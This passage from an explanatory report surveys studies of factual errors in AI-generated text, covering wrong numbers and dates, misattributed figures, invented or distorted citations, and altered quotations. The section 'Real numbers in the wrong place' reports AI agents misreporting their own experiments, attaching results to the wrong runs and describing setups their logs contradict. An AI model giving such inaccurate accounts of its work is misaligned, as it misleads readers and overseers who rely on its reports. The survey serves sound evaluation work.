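To estimate the rarity of a claim rather than of its subject, a checker could count the pages that mention both names in the claim, as Kandpal and colleagues did. Wikipedia would be a reasonable place to count, because its counts put trivia questions in much the same order as counts from four large collections of training text, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. The counts are crude, though, since only a third of 300 sampled documents that mentioned both names contained enough information to answer the question.

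Kandpal and colleagues knew the correct answers, but a checker has only the model's answer. If a biography wrongly says that Dante was born in Siena, few pages may support the claim, but many will mention both names for other reasons. If it names an obscure village instead, a low count of pages mentioning both names could mean that the fact is rare or that it is false. Either would be a good reason to check the claim, so the count may still help in choosing what to check, even though it no longer measures rarity alone.

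## Numbers, dates and names

Numbers and dates are wrong somewhat more often than other details in AI-generated text. The difference is hard to measure because most studies sort only the errors by type, not all the claims they checked. This gives each type's share of errors but not its error rate.

### Error rates in biographies

The most detailed rates come from ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 dataset. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) transferred the human labels from whole claims to the words that made them true or false. They divided 157 biographies into 18,785 short units, which they call entities, although the units cover all the text, not just names. For example, one biography calls Lanny Flaherty an American actor born on December 18, 1949. The original annotators had accepted the nationality and rejected the date, so "American" counts as correct and "December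 18, 1949" as wrong. GPT-4o assigned the unit labels, and the researchers checked them by hand. Overall, 15% of the units were wrong.

Yeh and colleagues then sorted the individual words by part of speech. In this table, the last column multiplies the two before it:

| Kind of word | Share of all words | Error rate | Wrong words per 1,000 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 16 |
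| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 59 |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 57 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21 |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% | 18 |

Numbers have the highest error rate, but they are so rare that prepositions account for more wrong words. The error rate for numbers is only 2.6 points higher than for common nouns. With only about 1,350 numbers in the dataset, that gap would be borderline significant even if every word were independent, and they aren't, because all the words in a unit share one label. This sharing also inflates the rate for numbers. If ChatGPT gets only the day of a birth date wrong, the correct year counts as an error too.

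People's names had the lowest error rate of any type of name, at 13.4%. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt already contained the subject's name. For example, ChatGPT is unlikely to get "Lanny Flaherty" wrong when the user has just typed it, but it could easily get the name of his drama teacher wrong. The 13.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model makes errors in names it has to remember.

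The error rate also varied by position within a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. English sentences often start with a name or pronoun and end with a place or date, as in "was elected as the town's Mayor in 1988". The type of claim therefore overlaps with its position, and these figures can't show which matters more.

### Claims, topics and shares of errors

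Fact-checkers need error rates for claims rather than words, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing them. The researchers used a program to find names, dates and numbers in labelled claims from English biographies and Chinese descriptions of Wikipedia subjects, then calculated what share of each type appeared in false claims. The share was especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and man-made objects.

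This method counts a false claim as an error for every type of detail the claim contains. If a biography gives the wrong year for Marta Lindqvist's *Mosses of the North*, the error counts against the title as well as the year. This makes the types look more alike than they are, so the real gap between dates and other details is probably larger than the one Qiu and colleagues found. But the method is practical because a program can pick out all the claims that contain a date before anyone checks them.

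The highest published error rates for numbers and dates are for conversation topics rather than individual claims. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers from 400 real conversations and found errors in 31.4% of them. They sorted the conversations into 24 topics by the user's first question. The error rate was 60% for both "Math & Number Problems" and "Dates, Time & Calendar Info", compared with 42% for the next highest topic.

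These error rates are for answers about a topic, not for claims that contain a number or date. Asking a chatbot to solve an equation tests its ability to calculate. The typical words in the date topic include "today", "yesterday" and "tomorrow", which suggests that many users were asking for the current date. A model without access to a clock or calendar can only guess it.

The samples are also small. Each topic has about 17 conversations on average, or 33 answers, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The conversations date from 2023, and nearly half are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

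Two other findings describe what share of errors were of a certain kind. Mistakes about times and attributes were common in RAGTruth's business descriptions, but the records behind them are full of such details, so there were many chances to get one wrong. In a third of PerplexityAI's errors, a word or two contradicted Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined only 30 errors, so the true share could be between about 17% and 53%.

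### Real numbers in the wrong place

When AI agents report their own experiments, many of the wrong numbers are real results attached to the wrong thing. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The benchmark's creators published the agents' files along with their papers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could look for the source of each number.

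They sampled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Each had at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, so the sample leaves out years and other whole numbers. The annotators saw each number in context, together with the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files. They used four labels:

- Traceable (158 numbers): the files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes.
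- Wrong source (47): the value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or dataset.
- Not found (6): nothing in the files supports the value.
- Not a claim (45): the number is a setting and not a result, or the software extracted it by mistake.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The researchers deliberately sampled many numbers that their automatic checker could trace, so 53 out of 211 results isn't an error rate. Reweighting to correct for this sampling lowered the share from the wrong source to 81%.

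A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 41. The first annotator then revised four labels that broke the written rules, which raised agreement to 45.

The wrong-source numbers followed several patterns:

| Pattern | What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045 as the error of the new method | a standard deviation from a different run |
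| Wrong model | 0.9992 as the fidelity of the new method | the fidelity of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| Wrong aggregation | an average over three runs | the result of a single run |
| Wrong condition | 0.144 as the error of a control using raw input | the error of a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | 1.57 as a multiplier for computing overhead | a step that took 1.57 seconds |
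| Setting, not result | 0.1000 as an encoder's result | a value in the training configuration |

Some of the 47 matches may be coincidences. The agents' files contain so many values that a number can easily match one by chance, and the 0.1000 in the table occurs 24 times. When the researchers slightly altered the numbers in the papers, about 87% of the altered values also matched something in the files. So an invented number would usually have a match too, and the annotators could have labelled it "wrong source".

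Coincidence probably doesn't explain all the matches, though. When the researchers ignored bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, 91% of the unsupported numbers still had a match, compared with 72% of the altered ones. Only a few matches were as remote as the timing in the table. Most came from a related result, such as the same metric for another model, where a careless writer would pick up the wrong number.

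#### Financial filings and databases

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) compares each number with the one at the place the agent cites, to avoid coincidental matches. The researchers tested agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 540 questions about 2,163 documents, mostly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims were what the researchers call "right number, wrong account". The agent had copied the number correctly but given it the wrong meaning, or had done correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

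For example, one question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. In other cases, DeepSeek reported a company's debt from the wrong quarter, and Claude read a column of dollars as thousands, turning $542 into $0.54 million.

On Zhu and colleagues' questions about groups of firms, around 91% of the numbers matched the cited source, but fewer than half referred to the right firms, period, unit and quantity. The researchers chose many of their questions because the filings make such mistakes likely, so the share of misattributed numbers could be lower for ordinary questions. They also scored only numbers, so their results don't show whether numbers are wrong more often than other claims.

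*DataSTORM* (2026) gives an error rate for numbers in reports that an AI system wrote from databases. One of its authors compared 50 numerical claims from 18 reports with the tables they cited. The author judged 86% of the claims faithful to the table and 10% unfaithful, and was unsure about the other 4%. This check didn't include other kinds of claim, so it's unclear whether 10% is high for such reports.

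### Why it isn't enough to find the number

The simplest automatic check is to search the source for the reported number. This can catch a number that has no source, but it misses a misattributed number, which by definition appears in the source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran this check on the agents' result files, and it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers.

Searching only the sources cited near a claim is stricter. *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, gives a number its best score if it appears in a source cited nearby, either exactly or after conversion to a standard form. But the 256 shares would pass this test too, because the filing that GPT-6 Astra used contains that figure.

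Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at what the number describes. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels next to matching values in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers, and accepts the original only if its score is high enough and higher than all ten of theirs. The checker accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but it didn't accept about half of the traceable ones, so most of the numbers it doesn't accept are traceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones.

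The researchers also ran their checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 submissions. On average, it accepted 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, but only 8% to 17% for seven of the nine agents. Accuracy can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers estimate that the checker recognises only about a third of traceable numbers. At that rate it could hardly accept 76% of any agent's numbers, so it must work better on GPT-6 Astra's papers, perhaps because their wording is closer to the labels in the files.

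A person who checks a number should therefore check the row, column, unit and period as well as the digits. A wrong number may not look odd. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compares human errors with those of language models, and finds that most of the models' wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. Models also often replaced a name with another of the same kind, such as Shinzo Abe with a different former prime minister of Japan. The name errors came from ordinary model answers, but the number errors came from a dataset whose creators had induced them, so number errors that occur naturally may differ.

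### Precise claims and vague ones

Numbers and dates may seem more error-prone than other claims partly because they are easier to refute. One document can show that someone wasn't born on December 18, 1949, but probably no single document could show that they weren't influential.

Precision causes more errors even when the checking is perfect. Someone born on December 18, 1949 was also born in 1949, so the year alone is at least as likely to be right as the full date. Precise claims are also harder to guess. Suppose a model knows 70% of the facts of each type and guesses the rest. It will get about 30% of birthdays wrong, but only 15% of facts with two equally likely answers. These differences are real, and a checker can use them. Comparing precise claims with vague ones is unfair only if the vague claims are baseless just as often and the annotators let them pass.

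The biographies provide some evidence that vague wording does not usually avoid being marked wrong. Text outside names, dates and numbers had an error rate of 18.2%, compared with more than 30% for many types of name, but an earlier version of the HalluEntity paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, explains that neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as correct, which lowers that rate. Adjectives and common nouns are a fairer comparison, and their error rates of 28.9% and 33.6% are close to the 36.2% for numbers. Adjectives should have had a much lower rate if vague wording were usually marked correct.

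One likely reason they didn't is the definition of an error. The biographies' annotators checked whether Wikipedia supported a claim, so a vague claim could count as an error without being shown to be false. But some of the wrong adjectives may just be part of longer phrases that were wrong for another reason, since each unit has a single label.

Ren and colleagues defined errors differently, counting an answer as wrong if it conflicted with known facts, the user's question or the conversation. No answers in the humour and friendly greetings topics had errors, presumably because they contained little that could conflict with anything. Differences in how easily answers can be refuted therefore probably explain part of the gap between those topics and the ones about numbers and dates. This explanation is less convincing for the gap between numbers and topics such as geography (32%) or medicine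 (36%), where answers also make many checkable claims.

The agents' papers allow a better test because their files can be used to refute descriptions as well as numbers. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, marked all 135 submissions against detailed criteria. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper's description matched the code, and 38% of those on whether its numbers could be traced. For example, one paper described an "identical schedule" across conditions when the records showed different schedules.

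These failure rates are for criteria, though, and a single criterion can cover several claims. Some of the mismatched descriptions also contained wrong numbers, such as 400 rounds of training instead of the 320 in the logs. The comparison is a reason to check claims without numbers too, but it doesn't show that they are wrong more often.

A cleaner test would label numeric and descriptive claims in the same texts and count unverifiable claims separately from unsupported ones. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) defines these categories for investment reports written by AI agents. A numeric claim is one that readers can check against a measurable value, such as a price or date, while a descriptive claim depends on something like a company's legal status or a change of policy. If fewer descriptive claims were unsupported but many more were unverifiable, much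 of their apparent accuracy would come from the difficulty of checking them.

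## Citations

A citation can go wrong in three ways. The cited work may not exist, its details (such as the authors, year or page numbers) may be wrong, or it may not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example of the third. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing language models, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited "Wei et al., 2024". SimpleQA exists, and the authors and year are right. But its creators required answers that don't change over time, so the source contradicts the claim.

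A reference failure means that the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong. For example, a model might describe SimpleQA correctly but misdate it to 2022, or it might cite a test that nobody ever made, which leaves no authors or contents to compare. A content failure occurs when the work exists but doesn't contain what the text attributes to it.

The same mistake can count as a content failure or a reference failure, depending on where the checker starts. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, describes a model that gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a Covid vaccine and named the right trial, but added the database number of an ophthalmology study. A checker who looks up the number finds a real paper on an unrelated subject, which is a content failure, while one who looks up the trial finds the right paper with the wrong number, which is a reference failure.

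### References written from memory

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without web search on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. Some prompts asked for at least eight papers on a topic, either influential older works or recent advances. Others supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to pick five. The models produced 69,557 citations, and a program searched for each one in three databases of academic papers (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar).

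The program scored each citation's best match from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 60\,T + 20\,A + 20\,Y$$

$T$ is the number of words that appear in both titles divided by the number that appear in either. $A$ measures how well the authors match, and $Y$ indicates whether the year matches. The table compares some invented citations with one real paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai and colleagues (2025), taking $Y$ to be 0 or 1.

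| Citation | $T$ | $A$ | $Y$ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Large Language Models Hallucinate*, right authors, 2025 | 4/5 | 1 | 1 | 88 | confirmed (80 or more) |
| The same, but dated 2023 | 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 68 | probably real (65 to 79) |
| The exact title, wrong authors, 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | near miss (50 to 64) |
| *Why Neural Networks Hallucinate*, right authors, 2023 | 2/6 | 1 | 0 | 40 | distant resemblance (30 to 49) |
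| *Sources of Error in Chatbots*, wrong authors, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | no resemblance (below 30) |

In the main results, Naser counts every citation scoring below 80 as a hallucination, including those that are probably real. In a second analysis, Naser lowers the threshold to 65. The bottom row gives the total counts for the ten models.

| Model | Citations | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
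| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
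| All | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower threshold gives a much closer estimate of the share of cited works that don't exist. A model with web search checked a sample and found that 71 of 75 "probably real" citations were real, as were 8 of 75 that scored below 65. If those proportions hold for the whole dataset, about 17% of the cited works don't exist. Most of the 42% therefore refer to real works but get details wrong, such as the title or year.

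Naser also sorted the 29,028 citations that scored below 80 into four groups by score. Of these citations, 58.3% were probably real, 31% were near misses, 4.7% distantly resembled a real work and 6% resembled none. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones.

This is convincing for the probably real group but less so for the near misses. An invented title about the seismic design of steel frames will share words with many real titles. If one of those papers came out in the same year, matching half the title words is enough for a score of 50. Naser didn't score made-up but plausible titles for comparison, so the 6% is better read as a minimum for outright invention.

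The rates for individual models probably understate how often they make mistakes when citing from memory. At the threshold of 80, 55.0% of citations were unverified when the prompt asked for influential older works, and 74.1% when it asked for recent ones. Both figures are above the overall 41.7%, so other citations must have had a lower rate, most likely those picked from supplied lists.

Every model did worse on recent works, which had less time to appear in training data. Rates also varied by subject, with 26.6% in AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering.

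Agreement between models may help to identify which references are likely to be real before anyone looks them up. Titles that only one model cited matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models cited. But models that pick from the same list of real papers will often agree, so these figures probably exaggerate how useful agreement is for references written from memory. Naser's claim that models invent references only when asked for them has even weaker support, because the prompts for the comparison group told the models not to cite anything.

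The largest models, which Naser left out, also invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24,518 responses to requests for biomedical references. A search found no work with the given title for 55.4% of all responses, 18.5% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 14.5% of those from GPT-5.5.

### Real works with wrong details

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether models get citation details right, separately from whether the cited papers exist. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. All three models could search the web.

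The models got 83.6% of the citation fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. About 10% of fields were missing, and about 6% had a value that was wrong or only partly right.

| Field | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
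| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All nine fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Even with search, the error rate is about two and a half times as high for little-cited papers as for highly cited ones. But accuracy varies by system. On the newest papers, Gemini got 83.4% of fields right and GPT-5 got 56.9%.

The accuracy figures for authors are inflated because the prompt already contained the first author's name, and the main test checked only that surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all surnames to match, accuracy across all papers fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. A third of the entries that failed the stricter test left out co-authors.

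Wrong details also tend to occur together. When the year, first author or publication type was wrong, the journal and DOI were usually wrong too. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to models replacing the whole record with another one rather than changing a single field. A wrong year is therefore a good reason to check the entire reference. A splitter that turns each detail into a separate claim will count one replaced record as several errors.

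### Invented references in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked for non-existent references among the 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The papers came from four collections. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law) contain preprints, which authors post before peer review, while PubMed Central contains published biomedical articles.

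The researchers matched the references by title in several steps:

1. A program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that weren't academic references, and the program repaired badly extracted titles and searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear match or if several papers cited it consistently.

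A reference that fails all three steps isn't necessarily invented. Some real works are missing from the databases, and some titles contain typing errors. These problems existed before chatbots did, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore used that earlier level as a baseline and estimated

$$\text{invented share} \approx \text{unmatched share now} - \text{unmatched share before chatbots}$$

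The share of invented references in a whole collection can be estimated without deciding which individual references are invented. In August 2025 the estimates were 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 1.91% for SSRN and 0.27% for PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

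The true number is probably higher, because the method misses real titles listed with the wrong authors or year, and it can miss an invented title once several papers have copied it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for publications that other papers cite but that don't exist.

Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science. On arXiv, they were also more common in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. Most affected papers had only a few invented references, so a reader who finds that most of a paper's references are real can't assume that they all are.

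These rates don't measure how often models invent references. A reference reaches a published paper only if an author used a model to find it and nobody removed it. As a rough formula,

$$\text{published rate} = u \times h \times s$$

where $u$ is the share of references that come from a model, $h$ is the share of those that are invented, and $s$ is the chance that an invented one survives. If models supply 5% of references, invent 16% of them and half of those survive, the published rate is 0.4%. It is also 0.4% if models supply 20%, invent 2% and all of those survive. The rise since 2024 could therefore come entirely from greater use, even if models became more reliable over the same period.

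Of the four subjects in Naser's audit, AI had the lowest rate, but computer science has one of the highest rates in published papers, probably because computer scientists use language models more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 79% of non-existent references pass arXiv's moderators, and that 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version. Nobody knows how many fake references authors delete before submission, though that step may remove the most. The references that remain are also likely to be the most plausible. The same selection applies to invented cases in court filings.

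### Reference and content failures in HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to measure both kinds of failure in the same answers. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Except on coding questions, the prompt requires the model to cite a source for every factual claim.

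In law, research and medicine, the researchers tested each model on 100 conversations per subject and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims. Their judge works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that both cite a source and attribute something to it.
2. The judge searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence, and downloads web pages and PDFs.
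3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't tell, a model with its own search tool decides.

The judge fails a reference if any detail is wrong, and it fails a claim that has only partial support. In one case, it rejected a reference that people had accepted, because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A person who reviewed 100 of its decisions on legal claims agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content.

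The table gives error rates for some of the models. The coding column shows the share of whole answers with at least one invented package, function or similar mistake, so it isn't comparable with the other columns.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
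| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner (V3.2) | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

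These error rates are far above those for biographies because the questions are deliberately difficult and every claim needs an exact source. The models tested are from 2025, and within each family, larger and newer models generally do better. Law has the lowest error rates without search but improves the least with it. With search, GPT-5.2's error rate in law rose slightly, while Claude Opus 4.5's error rates in research and medicine fell by about two thirds.

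#### Little-cited papers and later answers

Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the published rates combine the two. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models for details such as the author names or DOI of real papers with fewer than 50 citations, and of papers that don't exist. The models made more errors about the real papers and more often declined to answer about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to guess when it has seen a few traces of a paper.

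For a checker, an obscure real title may therefore be a greater risk than a completely unfamiliar one. But the test doesn't include well-known papers, so the best comparison between well-known and little-cited work is still Rao and Callison-Burch's, which covers only details, not content.

Error rates rose in later answers in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, and the fall to follow-up questions that narrowed the coding task. The seven models later repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in their first answers to research questions, and five of them repeated less than 10%, so most wrong references in later answers are probably new. Follow-up questions may also ask for more specific information, which would make later answers less accurate even without earlier mistakes.

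### Overstated descriptions of real papers

A model can misdescribe a paper even when the prompt contains it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave six systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 40 research questions from papers accepted at a conference on language models. Each question came with the titles, years and abstracts of 10 to 33 related papers, and the systems had to say whether anyone had already studied it. The conference's reviewers had accepted the conference papers as new, and separate checks found that none of the related papers answered the questions.

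Zyskind graded how much of a question each cited paper covers, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers it). A 3 means one core part differs, such as the method or the outcome, and a 2 means several do. A "near-match claim" presents a paper as a 3 or 4, and it counts as wrong if an independent check by GPT-6 Astra grades the paper 2 or lower. Of 38 such claims, 26 (68%) failed this check. When the systems searched for papers themselves, 34 of 43 (79%) failed.

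One question was whether a language model can use a few of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered that this had been substantially studied and cited a paper on simulating users' privacy decisions, but that paper covers other privacy settings and uses a much longer history for each user.

The 68% error rate covers only claims of close overlap, on questions chosen because they were new, so it isn't a general error rate for descriptions of papers. It is based on only 38 claims, and its 95% interval runs from 38% to 100%. When questions differed from a published study in just one part, most claims of close overlap were right.

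The errors are still purely errors of content, since the papers were real and the models didn't have to remember their details. When Zyskind had each system check its own near-match claims separately, usually with the full text of the paper, the systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones.

### What search changes

Search greatly reduces reference failures, but it has a less consistent effect on content failures. Fan and colleagues publish separate rates for the two in research questions. Their judge's instructions count every reference failure as a content failure too, because a source that can't be identified can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures leaves the claims that cite a correct reference but misdescribe it:

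| Model | Reference failure | Content failure only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |

With search, reference failures fell by about four fifths. Content failures stayed level for GPT-5.2 and halved for Claude Opus 4.5, so search didn't simply turn invented references into misdescribed ones. Because reference failures fell more sharply, the share of errors that were content failures rose from 62% to 88% for GPT-5.2 and from 54% to 76% for Claude.

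The difference between the two models may come from the sources they choose. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many of those papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly. A model that finds a paper but reads only its abstract can get every detail of the reference right and still guess at the contents.

Search doesn't guarantee a real source either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses led to no working page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive missed. A Google research agent that cited 113 addresses per query had the highest rate, 13.3%,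 but OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5%.

Jeong found an even sharper contrast between reference and content failures when three open models used search tools to answer unsolved biomedical research questions. The models invented only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers they cited. One judge found that 15.9% of the real identifiers led to a paper that didn't support the claim, and another found 10.6%.

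These rates look much lower than HalluHard's, but HalluHard counts partial support as a failure. The first judge found full support for only 37% of the citations and partial support for another 47%, so the failure rate under HalluHard's rule would be 63%. The judge normally read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text. However, a smaller check with full texts gave a similar rate of unsupported citations.

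A reference can also be real and correct but irrelevant, which a database lookup would not catch. *BizSage* (2026) compares its own research agent with others on writing literature surveys. One of the others, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references in 20 surveys, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields.

"Citation" is too broad to be a single type of claim. Looking up every reference would catch 38% of GPT-5.2's citation errors on research questions when it writes from memory, but only 12% when it searches. For Claude, the figure falls from 46% to 24%. A clean reference list is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when the model used search, even though text written with search has fewer errors overall.

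The two checks also take different amounts of work. A program can look up every reference in a report, but someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports a claim. A checker with limited time could look up all the references, then read the sources for a sample of the claims whose references passed. Combining the results of both checks into one "citation error rate" would hide whether the remaining errors are ones a database can find.

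## Quotations

Quotation marks mean that the words inside them are someone's exact words, so a quotation has to meet a stricter standard than other claims. It can be wrong even when the source is real and the text describes the source correctly.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to collect mistakes in chatbots' answers about the news. Their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes quotations with invented words, altered words or the wrong speaker. Its categories for quotations don't include genuine words cut so that their meaning changes. For example, a reviewer might write that *Mosses of the North* "would be the best guide to northern mosses if its names could be trusted". Quoting only "the best guide to northern mosses" would turn this complaint into praise, even though every word is genuine and in the right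 order.

| Failure | Example | Are the words in the source? | Does the source support the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Gemini quotes a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | no | usually not |
| Altered words | Perplexity rewrites a union leader's complaint about pay | only some | sometimes |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credits President Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's phrase, "balanced and fair" | yes | no |
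| Misleading cut | the invented book review | yes | no |

A program can search the source for any text in quotation marks, which catches the first two failures. The other two pass that search, so someone has to read the surrounding passage to catch them. The search also misses words that a model copies without quotation marks, which an evaluator at the US broadcaster NPR found in one of Perplexity's answers.

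### Right meaning, wrong words

In May 2025, BBC journalists asked Perplexity why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted Sharon Graham, leader of the union Unite, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article that Perplexity cited, she said they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

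Perplexity's full quotation makes much the same complaint as Graham's sentence and gives the same figure, but only 7 of its 14 words appear in hers. An automatic judge that splits text into claims might reduce the quotation to "Graham said members couldn't accept pay cuts of up to £8,000". The article supports that claim, so the quotation would pass. Only a comparison of the wording shows that Graham was misquoted.

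Other alterations also change the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". In an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", replacing a general principle with a judgement about one country.

Some altered quotations probably begin as someone else's paraphrase. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. An evaluator at Radio-Canada thought the error probably came from those reports.

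People can make the same mistake when they work from AI summaries. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of 53 posts by the journalist Peter Vandermeersch contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools, worked from the summaries and used quotations where he should have paraphrased.

### Chatbots' answers about the news

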